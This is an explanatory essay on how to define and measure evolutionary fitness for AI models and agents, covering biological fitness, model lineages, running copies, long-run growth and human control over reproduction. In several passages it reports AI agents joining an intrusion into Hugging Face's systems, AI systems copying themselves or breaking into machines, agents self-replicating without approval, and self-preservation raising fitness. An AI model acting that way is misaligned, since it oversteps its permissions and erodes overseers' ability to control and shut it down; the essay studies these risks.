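# Defining and Measuring Fitness for AI Models and Agents

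## What fitness means in biology and what an AI population consists of

In evolutionary biology, fitness is an organism's tendency to leave descendants in its environment. Biologists use it to say which of two types natural selection favours, and by how much. Computer scientists have borrowed the idea for decades, in programs that generate many candidate solutions to a problem and build on the best. More recently, researchers have applied it to the risks of AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) cites work published from 2023 to 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry for the concern that selection among AI systems could favour traits harmful to people.

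Testing whether selection shapes AI systems requires a definition of success for them, and existing proposals disagree on one. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, treat an AI system's performance as the counterpart of reproductive fitness. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses scores across a set of benchmarks. In the theory of self-designing AIs, the deciding resource, at least at first, is computing power, which humans give to some systems and not others. If a developer switched off a high-scoring model after a month, the model would be very fit under the first two definitions and hardly fit under the third. Biologists had a similar debate decades ago, and the distinctions they drew also apply to AI.

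### What biologists count

*Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) defines absolute fitness, W, as the expected number of surviving offspring per individual over one complete life cycle, so it depends on both survival and fertility. If a seed has a 2% chance of growing into a mature plant, and a mature plant sheds 100 seeds, then W = 0.02 × 100 = 2, and the population doubles every generation. If none of the seeds sprouted, W would be zero even if each plant shed a thousand.

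Relative fitness is the fitness of one type divided by that of a rival, or by the population average. Suppose a second type of plant also sheds 100 seeds, but 2.5% of them survive. Its absolute fitness is 2.5, and its fitness relative to the first type is 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. A type's share in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. So if the two types start equal in number, the second makes up 56% of the next generation and 61% of the one after. The first type's share falls even though its numbers double each generation.

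*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes absolute fitness as a property of a single type that bears on whether that type will die out. Relative fitness compares two types and bears on which will take over. People easily confuse the two in a growing market, where a model can add users every month while a faster-growing rival takes over.

In the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard 1970 formulation, evolution by natural selection requires three conditions: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants differ in fitness. Fitness differences alone are not enough because, without inheritance, the offspring of successful individuals have no advantage over others, and the population doesn't change from one generation to the next.

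### The tautology problem and the role of luck

The easiest way to measure an organism's fitness is to count the offspring it actually had. This number is its realized fitness, and for a long time many biologists treated it as the definition of fitness. But biologists also want fitness to explain why some organisms leave more offspring than others. If fitness is defined as the number of offspring, then "the fitter organisms out-reproduce the less fit" means only that the organisms that reproduce more reproduce more. Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, trace this circularity objection back to Samuel Butler in 1879, and creationists still use it.

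Most of the later debate about fitness starts from the propensity interpretation, which Robert Brandon proposed in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979. On this view fitness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, and its fragility explains why it shatters if someone drops it. Similarly, an organism's traits and surroundings give it certain chances of leaving no offspring, one, two and so on. Brandon combined those chances into a single figure by multiplying each possible number of offspring by its probability and adding up the results. An animal with a 20% chance of no offspring, a 30% chance of one and a 50% chance of three has an expected fitness of 1.8. This figure describes what would happen on average, and the young that biologists count in the field are evidence about it.

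Suppose two identical twins live in the same valley. Lightning kills one at fifteen, and the other goes on to have five children. Their realized fitness is zero and five, but their expected fitness was the same, since they had the same traits in the same environment and the lightning could as easily have hit the other twin. Inferring a difference in expected fitness from how many children each had would mistake the effect of chance for an effect of their traits.

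Biologists use the term drift for changes in a population's mix of types that come from this kind of luck rather than from differences in fitness. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to rare surnames vanishing from small villages even though nothing selects against them. Drift is stronger in small populations for the same reason that short runs of coin flips are more often lopsided than long ones. Three flips of a fair coin land all heads or all tails a quarter of the time, while in 300 flips the share of heads falls between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time. Drift can also eliminate a type that has a real advantage. Smith and colleagues simulate a population of 20 in which a single newcomer has a selective advantage of 12.5%, and by their formula it takes over only about one time in four. Otherwise it dies out, usually early, while it still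 has few descendants.

Telling drift from selection after the fact is harder than defining the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* gives a case in which biologists have measured two types' fitness in the ratio 7 to 3, and then both types leave equal numbers of offspring in a later generation. That generation may have been a fluke, or the types may have been equally fit all along and the earlier 7 to 3 was the fluke. Still earlier censuses can't settle the question, because luck may have shaped those too. The entry's solution is to get some evidence about fitness that doesn't come from counting offspring, by finding out what the traits do for their bearers. That seems right, though the problem is less serious where an experiment can be repeated. Microbiologists can run the same competition in many flasks and average the results, since luck will differ from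 flask to flask. Nobody can rerun the 2025 market for AI models, so judging their fitness has to depend more on evidence about their traits.

The main objection to the propensity view is that a single expected number of offspring may not predict which type wins. Fruit flies with a mutation called grandchildless, for example, have the normal number of offspring, but all of those offspring are sterile, so the flies have no grandchildren. Timing also matters. An organism that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 a day and dies at a rate of 0.1 a day leaves two offspring on average, and so does one with both rates doubled, but the second type's numbers grow twice as fast. Variance in offspring number matters too, even when the averages are equal.

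Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, reply that all of these cases count against Brandon's formula but not against the propensity itself. An organism can have a disposition to leave descendants even if the number of offspring in the next generation is a poor summary of it. They offer a replacement formula based on long-run growth, but concede that it does not cover populations where crowding affects fitness or where population size fluctuates chaotically. That is a large concession, since Smith and colleagues hold that crowding affects every biological population. Smith and colleagues also argue that no single number captures evolutionary success, even in very simple models, and that a modeller should start from births and deaths and derive the long-term quantity that the question requires.

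Another group of philosophers, the statisticalists, deny that fitness causes anything and regard it as a statistical summary of births and deaths. The dispute is still open, but it makes little difference to someone collecting data on AI systems, who has to distinguish the number of descendants a system actually leaves from the number it would be expected to leave in either case.

### What there is to count in AI

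A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A checkpoint is a file that stores the weights at one moment. Each time someone loads that file onto hardware and executes it, they create a running copy, and a popular model may have many thousands of copies running at once from the same file. An agent is a model together with the instructions, tools and code that let it carry out tasks over many steps, so two agents with identical weights can behave differently.

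Companies release models in two main ways. With hosted access, the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests to those servers, so the company decides how many copies run. With downloadable weights, anyone can download, run and alter the checkpoint, and the developer can't reliably tell how often this happens. Most of the public record concerns downloadable models. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, held 1.86 million models when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed it in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), and Gilestro puts the number above three million by 2026.

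New models and new copies come from old ones through a handful of operations:

| Operation | What happens | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicating or downloading a checkpoint | Someone copies the file | An exact copy, idle until someone runs it |
| Starting a running copy | Hardware loads the weights and executes them | An exact copy, in use |
| Quantization | A developer rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware | A near-copy with slightly altered behaviour |
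| Fine-tuning | A developer trains the existing weights further on new data | A modified descendant |
| Adapter | A developer trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals untouched | A modified descendant that cannot run without its parent |
| Merge | A developer combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them | A modified descendant with more than one parent |
| Distillation | A developer trains one model on the outputs of another | A descendant in behaviour, with no weights handed down |

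Quantization is hard to classify as making either a copy or a new model. The developer wants the same model in a smaller file, but the weights change and Hugging Face lists the result as a separate model. The usual term "derivative model" covers quantizations, fine-tunes, adapters and merges, all of which start from a parent's weights. A model and all its descendants form a lineage.

Distillation needs only a parent's outputs, so a hosted model can have distilled descendants outside the company that owns it. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues draw don't include these links. Gilestro does treat training on a parent's output as inheritance, and his experiments show why, since a child may never learn what its parent rarely produces. When he retrained an image generator only on its own output, it went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Chance caused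 part of this loss, as in the villages, and the generator's bias towards its most common images sped it up.

Lewontin's conditions clearly fail among the running copies of one checkpoint. The copies are identical, so if one runs for a week and another for a minute, the difference comes from the task, the hardware or the customer. Selection has no inherited variation to act on unless agents built on the same weights carry different instructions or memories and pass these on. Variation does exist between checkpoints, and *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* accordingly treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve. It classes the training of a single model as development, closer to an embryo's growth than to natural selection. The paper argues that models form a Darwinian population, assuming that descendants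 inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture or training data, and that performance affects which models people keep and build on. The first assumption is close to true by construction for anything that starts from a parent's weights, but the second needs evidence.

Laufer and colleagues studied inheritance by comparing the descriptive text attached to models, which covers things like licence, language and task. They found that members of a family resemble one another more than randomly chosen models do. They also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent are on average more alike than either is like the parent, a pattern that small random mutations would not produce. This suggests that developers keep changing models in the same direction, so a trait can spread because offspring differ from their parents rather than because its bearers had more offspring.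 An accounting formula called the Price equation separates these two effects. However, the descriptive text doesn't measure behaviour, and two fine-tunes uploaded with the same software may share tags that their parent lacks, whatever their weights are like.

Even with a complete family tree, researchers must choose what to count. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. It had 18 immediate children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations, and only two of them, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. The base model's realized fitness was therefore 18 if every child counts, and five if a quantization is just the same model in a smaller file. It was two if only children that reproduced count, as the example of the grandchildless flies suggests. None of these figures measures how many copies of the model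 people were running.

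## Choosing what counts as reproduction for an AI system

The Granite model had 18, five or two offspring, depending on how offspring is defined. Anyone who defines fitness for AI has to choose that definition, and also decide what the individual is and over what period to count its offspring.

Suppose a company releases a model in January and publishes its weights. By June, the company is running 40,000 copies and outside developers have made 12 fine-tunes. In December, the company shuts down its copies and moves its customers to a successor, which it trained from scratch with the same methods. A researcher who counts the company's running copies would call the model a great success in June and extinct in December. A researcher who counts derivative models would get 12 on both dates. A researcher who thinks the training method is what reproduces would conclude that it survived the year,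 because the company used it to train the successor.

### What the individual is

Running copies of a model are the obvious individuals to count, since they use the hardware and serve the users, but a simple count gives a model that fits on a phone the same weight as one that fills a rack of servers. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a companion to their paper that equated fitness with performance, Lo and Zhao (2026) avoid this problem by defining the individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a chosen reference model. They call this unit an AI instance. A larger model consists of several instances, so population size measures computing power rather than the number of models in use.

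Suppose the reference model needs one chip. A large model with 1,000 running copies that each need eight chips then counts as 8,000 individuals, while a small model with 4,000 running copies that each need one chip counts as 4,000. The large model has twice the population of the small one, even though it has a quarter as many copies.

This measure makes sense because chips are scarce and AI systems compete for them, as in the theory of self-designing AIs. However, it can treat an efficiency gain as a fall in population. If the large model's developer quantized it to run on four chips, its measured population would halve, even though the same 1,000 copies would still be serving the same users. The developer might use the saved chips to run more copies, or might give them to a different model.

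Lo and Zhao then group instances into a lineage if they share a heritable policy, a tendency to act in a certain way that carries over from one round of training to the next. Their examples are a model family and a training recipe. This definition of descent is looser than the one behind the Hugging Face family trees, where a child has to start from its parent's weights. The December successor would belong to the January model's lineage despite inheriting none of its weights. Hendrycks (2023) similarly argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that developers who train from scratch still reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. This seems right as a description of inheritance, but it makes counting awkward, because somebody has to decide how similar two recipes must be to belong to one lineage, and companies borrow recipes from their rivals.

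*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers a more exotic candidate, in which a person and an AI device evolve as a single unit. For the pair to reproduce together, parents would have to copy the contents of their devices onto the devices their children inherit. Few if any families do this, so the idea doesn't help much with counting the models of 2026.

### What an offspring is

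Hendrycks uses the broadest definition, in which an AI system's fitness is its "degree of propagation". A system propagates if people copy it, if they imitate it, or if it becomes more prevalent than others. Hendrycks gives the example of the web browser Chrome. New features led more people to download and use it, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer, which had once dominated the market, with a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

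Chrome succeeded in both senses, since it had many users and a rival inherited its technology. An AI model can succeed in one sense without the other. A research model with hardly any users might supply the starting weights for hundreds of later models, while a popular hosted model might have no derivatives. "Degree of propagation" covers both senses without specifying how many users count as much as one derivative. This is enough for Hendrycks's purpose of showing that AI systems meet Lewontin's third condition, which only requires some variants to spread faster than others, but it is not enough to calculate how much faster they spread.

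Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, and an instance's offspring as the instances carried into the next cycle. Instances bring in resources, such as revenue and attention, that can support more instances. If a lineage has 8,000 instances in one cycle and 12,000 in the next, each instance in the first cycle left 1.5 offspring on average.

The drawback is that many things besides a model's behaviour affect how much hardware it gets. A company with patient investors can triple the computing power behind a model that few people want, and the model's realized fitness also triples. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out selection by the organizations that build and deploy AI. A researcher can still use the count, but would need other evidence to show that an AI model's own traits produced it.

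Some philosophers don't think fitness requires offspring. Frédéric Bouchard has argued that fitness is better understood as a lineage's capacity to persist, and that reproduction is only one way of persisting. A grove of quaking aspens, for example, can be a single plant with thousands of trunks growing from shared roots, and it can survive for thousands of years while producing few seedlings. The AI equivalent might be a fraud-detection model that a bank runs for ten years without anyone ever fine-tuning it, and it seems odd to call that model a failure for having no descendants.

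Hendrycks comes close to this position, arguing that evolution requires successive versions to resemble each other but not reproduction. He also expects self-preservation to raise an AI's fitness, for example when a company relies on a system so heavily in its daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive.

Persistence is problematic as a definition because files persist with almost no upkeep. An abandoned checkpoint on a backup drive has lasted as long as the bank's model. If the definition also required the model to be running, Lo and Zhao's count would already cover it, since an instance that stays in service is carried into the next cycle just as a new one is. The bank's model would score 1.0 per cycle, higher than a model that loses a tenth of its instances each cycle. So persistence looks more like one component of fitness than an alternative to it.

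When an offspring has several parents, researchers need a way to divide the credit among them. In a 2014 paper on human culture, Claire El Mouden and colleagues defined a person's cultural fitness by how much that person influences the traits of others. Researchers could divide the credit for a model in the same way. If a developer merges two models with weights of 70% and 30%, the parents could receive 0.7 and 0.3 of an offspring. Credit is harder to divide in distillation. A developer might train a new model on 95% web text and 5% output from someone else's model, but that 5% could account for most of the new model's manner and reasoning habits. Dividing the credit by amount of text would then give the other model far too little, and measuring its real influence would take experiments on the trained models.

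### The dispute over cultural fitness

Researchers who study culture faced most of these problems before AI made them pressing. They treat ideas, habits and tools as variants that spread from person to person, and some of them speak of a variant's cultural fitness. Others think the concept can't be fixed. Liane Gabora argued in 2011 that culture has no generations, because an idea that seems to have died out can become popular again. Pontus Strimling, Magnus Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson argued in 2009 that in some circumstances no single number could rank cultural variants by their success. Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, defend the concept against both objections.

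They answer Gabora by no longer using generations. One can instead measure what share of a population has a variant at one date and again at a later date, as biologists already do for species whose members breed repeatedly at different ages. This method also works well for AI, where Gabora's objection is a serious one. A developer can restore an archived checkpoint after two years, and developers can keep fine-tuning a base model while also fine-tuning its second-generation descendants.

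Researchers who use dates instead of generations must still choose an interval, and that choice can reverse the result. Ramsey and De Block distinguish how readily people take up a variant when they meet it from how long they keep it. Suppose two AI models start with no users in separate markets. Each month, half of the people who don't use model A start using it, and half of its users leave. For model B, 10% of non-users start each month and 2% of users leave. After one month, A has 50% of its market and B has 10%. A stays at 50% because it then loses as many users as it gains, while B overtakes it in the eighth month and eventually levels off at 83%. A researcher who compared the models after one month would call A fitter, and one who compared them after a year would call B fitter, even if both had accurate data.

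Strimling and colleagues' charge comes from the same two properties. They built an example in which variant 1 is as fit as variant 2 and as fit as variant 3, yet variant 3 is fitter than variant 2. Ramsey and De Block reply that fitness comparisons among living things can be inconsistent too. Among side-blotched lizards, orange-throated males beat blue-throated ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange. Biologists still use the concept of fitness, but they accept that a comparison holds only for a particular set of competitors in a particular environment. The reply works, but it limits how long a comparison between AI models stays useful, because their set of competitors changes every few weeks. A model's advantage over one rival in spring may not predict how it would do against a different rival in autumn.

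Ramsey and De Block count each variant once per person, so that they measure how many people have adopted it. If someone photocopies a drawing of a T-shirt a hundred times a day for a year, the number of copies grows quickly, but the design hasn't spread to anyone else. They compare counting the copies to measuring the success of white foxgloves by counting flowers, when a biologist would count plants. The AI version would be to count the people or firms that have adopted a model and ignore how many copies each of them runs.

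That rule is clear and hard to inflate, but it fits AI less well than T-shirts. One firm may run a single copy to tidy its meeting notes while another runs 50,000 to write software, and the two would count equally. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that starts other agents without any person adopting them. Ramsey and De Block allow exceptions where the copies themselves matter. Their example is cigarettes, since each one smoked might affect whether somebody else takes up smoking. Running copies of an AI model seem closer to cigarettes than to photocopies, because each one does something.

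### Whether running copies are offspring or growth

According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had run roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A company with a popular product might run a million copies of one model. Those copies could count as a million offspring or as the growth of a single organism.

There are good reasons to call this copying growth rather than reproduction. Each copy gets its weights from the same stored file, not from another copy, much as every flower on a foxglove grows from the same plant. Whoever controls the servers can also stop all the copies at once. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that even in nature a clone can be a single individual in scattered pieces. On this view, all the aphids descended asexually from one egg are parts of one large aphid.

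Microbiologists routinely count genetically identical bacteria. When two strains compete in a flask, they have to count cells because the winner is the strain whose cells come to outnumber the other's. The cells within each strain can be alike because selection is acting between strains. Similarly, a million identical copies of one model can be a million individuals when comparing it with a rival. Each copy also uses its own hardware and can crash on its own, and an agent with a memory may build up a record that no other copy has.

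A reasonable test for reproduction is whether a copy could survive and produce more copies if all the others disappeared. A bacterium passes this test, unlike a flower. A million copies on one company's servers mostly fail it, because they all depend on the same file and on the company's decision to keep running them. A million copies downloaded to different people's computers pass, because any one of those people could upload the file again after the developer had deleted the original. The downloaded copies are therefore closer to offspring, and the hosted ones closer to growth, even if the weights are the same.

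Counting hosted copies is still useful because it shows how large a presence the model has in the world, and a plant with more flowers tends to leave more seeds. But a researcher who treats the copies as a million independent successes will greatly overestimate how secure the lineage is.

### When copies fail together

Suppose a lineage triples in a good cycle and shrinks to 0.3 of its size in a bad one, and that the two are equally likely. Its average growth factor is (3 + 0.3) / 2 = 1.65, but a good cycle followed by a bad one multiplies its size by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, a loss of a tenth every two cycles. The equivalent growth factor per cycle is the geometric mean, √(3 × 0.3), or about 0.95. A rival that grows by a steady factor of 1.1 per cycle will overtake it, despite having a much lower average.

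After 20 cycles, ten good and ten bad, 1,000 copies of the erratic lineage would shrink to about 350, while 1,000 copies of the steady one would grow to about 6,700. The erratic lineage's *expected* size after 20 cycles is over 22 million. That figure is correct but misleading, because it comes mostly from a few histories with unusually many good cycles. The erratic lineage would be larger than the steady one in about a quarter of possible histories after 20 cycles, and in about a tenth after 100.

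All of this depends on the copies having the same luck. Suppose each copy's luck were instead drawn independently every cycle: half the time it leaves three copies, and otherwise it has a 30% chance of leaving one. The average is still 1.65, but good and bad luck now average out across the population. A thousand copies would nearly always become between 1,550 and 1,750, and the lineage would grow by about 65% per cycle. With shared luck the lineage dwindles, even though each copy has the same expected number of offspring.

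AI copies have plenty of ways to fail together. They share weights, so a flaw that attackers find in one is present in all of them, and they often share a data centre, a power supply and an owner. Lo and Zhao therefore define a lineage's growth rate as the expected logarithm of its growth factor:

growth rate = E[log(Nₜ₊₁ / Nₜ)]

Here Nₜ is the number of instances in cycle t, and E is the average over good and bad cycles, weighted by their probabilities. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so averaging them gives the growth rate that compounds over time. The erratic lineage has a growth rate of ½ log 3 + ½ log 0.3 = −0.05, so it shrinks in the long run. The steady one has a growth rate of log 1.1 = 0.095. Taking the exponential of −0.05 gives the geometric mean of 0.95 again.

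Lo and Zhao use this measure to ask whether selection could favour AI that spends resources on helping people. In one of their simulations, an instance that helps people gives up 10% of its offspring in a normal cycle. In 5% of cycles the whole lineage fails, and people restore only the instances that helped them. A purely selfish instance leaves two offspring in a normal cycle and none after a failure. Putting their numbers into the formula gives these results for three kinds of lineage:

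| Share of instances that help people | Factor in a normal cycle | Factor in a failure | Average factor | Long-run factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The selfish lineage has the highest average but dies out at the first failure. The half-and-half lineage does best in the long run because its helpful instances insure it against failure. Under these assumptions, the ideal share of helpful instances is the chance of failure divided by the fraction of reproduction lost by helping, 0.05 / 0.10, or one half. Both figures are per cycle, and Lo and Zhao point out that changing the length of a cycle changes the answer.

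This insurance works only if the instances choose separately. If all the instances in the half-and-half lineage acted together, helping people in some cycles and acting selfishly in others, a failure would eventually hit during a selfish cycle and wipe out the lineage. Lo and Zhao show that mixing brings no advantage when a lineage acts as one, and in this example the fully helpful lineage would win. So which behaviour selection favours depends partly on whether a million copies are many individuals or one large one.

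Real copies probably fall somewhere between acting as one and acting independently. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. If the agents had acted as one, either none or all of them would have taken part. But 700 is also far too many to explain by a few agents going astray independently, and we can't tell from the number alone how much the agents influenced each other.

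Long-run growth is the best of these measures for predicting which lineage will last, but the hardest to estimate. It depends heavily on rare disasters, and Lo and Zhao write that no record exists of failures of the kind in their model. A lineage that has had three good years may have avoided disaster through luck. The zero in the table is also a problem, because in the model a lineage with no instances left is permanently extinct, while a real developer may have a backup of the weights and restart it. The model can represent this as the lineage's ability to restore itself, but someone would have to estimate how often developers restart lineages this way.

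### Who controls reproduction

The definitions so far leave open who decides which systems get copied. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. Müller et al. expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario because even very simple self-copying programs have evolved such behaviour.

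The distinction matters for measurement because a breeder's criterion is easy to confuse with fitness. Racehorse breeders select for speed, but a horse's fitness is the number of foals it leaves. A champion gelding is fast but leaves no foals, so its fitness is zero. Similarly, a high-scoring model has little or no fitness if its developer soon switches it off. An ecosystem has no official criterion, so the only way to find out what succeeds is to count offspring.

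Maarten Boudry, who wrote *The Selfish Machine* with Simon Friederich, thinks that humans still firmly control how AI reproduces, as breeders do with animals. He and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be very dangerous. In a commentary on *Evolvable AI*, however, Boudry called its assessment of how close the world is to that point "overstated". An essay at Human Progress explains the idea with animals, calling a species domesticated if humans decide which animals mate and feral if the animals have regained that freedom. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them roam.

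Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can only test how a complex system behaves and may never see a rare catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other machines to do so, but concede that none of this resulted from evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

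That last argument is sound, but it applies only to systems that reproduce despite their breeders and pass on whatever helped them do so. In 2026 people still start nearly all running copies and make nearly all derivative models, or write the programs that do. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it feral, because control over its reproduction passes from the developer to other people.

The two labels also run together things that can vary separately. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots by whether humans help with selection and, separately, by whether humans help with reproduction, which gives four types. All four are conceivable for AI:

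- A developer who picks the best of ten fine-tunes and trains it further is doing both jobs.
- If software automatically sends more work to whichever model finishes soonest, and engineers start extra copies to keep up, people are helping with reproduction but not with selection.
- An agent might copy itself to new machines while its owner deletes the copies that misbehave, so that people do the selecting only.
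- If nobody deletes any, people are doing neither, and the agent is in an ecosystem in the full sense.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the breeder and ecosystem categories until those categories have measurable thresholds. One useful measure would be the share of new copies that start without a person's approval, though an agent that copies itself illicitly is unlikely to appear in company usage figures or Hugging Face's records.

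### Matching the definition to the question

A researcher can choose between these definitions based on the question being studied. Someone who wants to know how AI is affecting people this year needs to know which models they are using, and the number of fine-tunes of each model matters little. Someone who worries that a hidden flaw will spread into future models needs to count derivatives, including those of models that hardly anyone uses directly. Computing power and revenue are better for forecasting which developers' systems will be able to expand. A study should state what it counts as an individual and as offspring, and over what interval, because changing any of these can change which model ranks as fittest.

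| Question | What to count | What an offspring is | Main way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do users meet? | Usage, or running copies in use | One more copy in use | Treating copies that one company can switch off together as independent successes |
| How many people or firms have taken it up? | Adopters | One more adopter | Giving a firm with one copy the same weight as a firm with 50,000 |
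| What do later models inherit? | Derivative models, plus distilled ones where known | A model built from the parent's weights or outputs | Missing private and distilled descendants |
| What commands resources? | Computing power or revenue | Computing power carried into the next cycle | Mistaking an efficiency gain for a decline, or an investor's patience for a model's merit |
| Which lineage will last? | Expected log growth of one of the counts above | The same as for that count | Using the average factor, or a record too short to include a shared failure |

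## Measuring running copies, usage and revenue

When a company offers a model only through hosted access, there are no public downloads or derivative models to count. Outsiders have to estimate how many copies are running, and the model's share of usage and revenue, from financial accounts, records from services that pass requests to many companies' models, and the company's own announcements about its traffic.

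### Estimating running copies

Companies rarely announce how many copies of a model they are running, but they sometimes announce how many tokens their models process. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock writes 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 million a day, which gives a simple formula:

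running copies ≈ tokens per day / 4.32 million

If a company's models wrote 10 trillion tokens a day, it would have about 2.3 million copies running at once.

Google has given two recent figures that fit this formula. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier, through its APIs (the interfaces that let other software send requests to a model). That comes to 46 trillion tokens a day, or 10.7 million copies. In December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 4 Neon had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in roughly its first two weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks*). That is about 7.1 trillion a day, or 1.65 million copies. This second figure is more useful for measuring fitness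 because it covers a single model.

Both estimates are much too high, mainly because "processing" a token can mean either reading it or writing it. A model reads many tokens of a prompt at once but writes its answer one token at a time, so reading is far quicker. Most tokens are input. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports on requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to hundreds of models. The average request in late 2025 had over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so only about one token in sixteen was output.

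If Google's traffic has the same mix of input and output tokens, its models write 2.9 trillion tokens a day, which is enough work for 667,000 copies. Counting reading time changes this only slightly, because a copy that reads 10,000 tokens a second would take 0.6 seconds to read the average prompt and 8 seconds to write the answer. The mix matters much more. If a fifth of Google's tokens were output, the estimate would be 2.1 million copies.

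Batching lowers the number again. Companies save money by having one loaded copy of the weights work on many requests at once. For example, a copy that writes 3,200 tokens a second might serve 64 users at 50 tokens a second each. At 64 users per copy, 667,000 answers in progress would need only about 10,400 loaded copies.

Idle time has the opposite effect. Companies need enough hardware for the busiest hour of the day, so some loaded copies are idle at quieter times. If copies were busy only half the time on average, Google would have twice as many loaded as the token count implies. Agents also produce no tokens while they wait during a task, for example for a program they have written to finish running.

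| Step | All Google API traffic | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed per day | 46 trillion | 7.1 trillion |
| Copies, if every token were output | 10.7 million | 1.65 million |
| Answers in progress, if 1 token in 16 is output | 667,000 | 103,000 |
| Loaded copies, if each handles 64 answers at once | 10,400 | 1,600 |
| Loaded copies, if they are also idle half the time | 20,800 | 3,200 |

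The batch size and idle time in the table are illustrative, but plausible values for them change the answer by a factor of several hundred. The right row depends on the question. Someone studying how many separate tasks a model is doing would count answers in progress and add an allowance for waiting agents. Loaded copies are closer to the unit that competes for chips.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute numbers because many of the errors cancel. If two models have the same mix of input and output, speed and batch size, the ratio of their token counts equals the ratio of their running copies. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones, so the errors don't cancel if one model mostly writes software and the other mostly chats.

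The same problem affects measurements of growth over time. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average OpenRouter request grew from about 1,650 tokens to about 6,400. A company whose traffic followed that pattern could have reported almost four times as many tokens without answering any more requests. So the 40% rise at Google doesn't establish that the number of copies rose by 40%.

Another criticism of Google's figure is O'Shei's (2026) argument, in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, that much of the traffic is Google sending its own Search and Workspace queries through Gemini. O'Shei doesn't estimate how much. If this is right, the figure is a poor guide to how many customers have chosen Gemini. It can still be used to estimate running copies, because a copy that answers a search query uses as much hardware as one that a customer pays for directly.

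### Usage share

A model's usage share is its tokens divided by the tokens of all the models in the comparison. A company that serves only its own models can't calculate this, because it can't see the traffic of rival models. OpenRouter can, because its customers use one account to reach over 300 models from more than 60 providers, and choose a model for each request.

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used OpenRouter's records to study more than 100 trillion tokens. The records covered billions of requests over about two years, but most of the analysis concerned the 13 months to November 2025. For each request, the researchers had the model, the time, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the model called a tool, but not the text. They inferred what people used the models for from the output of a program that had sorted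 about 0.25% of prompts and answers into categories such as programming and roleplay.

The sample is huge but far from representative. The study leaves out models that people run on their own computers, companies' internal systems, much of the use by large businesses, and use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are especially easy to undercount because they are the ones people most often run themselves. Their share of OpenRouter's traffic fell during the study, but their total use may have grown.

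Google's figures give an idea of how much usage the OpenRouter data leave out. At the rate Google reported in October 2026, its APIs process 100 trillion tokens in a little over two days. OpenRouter's share of the market could therefore change a lot without the change being visible in these data. If a start-up outgrew OpenRouter and switched to an account with a model's developer, the study would record a lost user even though the model had gained a bigger customer.

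Usage share also depends on whether a model is free. xAI offered some of its models free through certain apps for a time, and Aubakirova and colleagues think this probably brought in many users who weren't developers. Tokens from free use belong in a count of what people are using, but they are little evidence of whether people would keep choosing the model once they had to pay.

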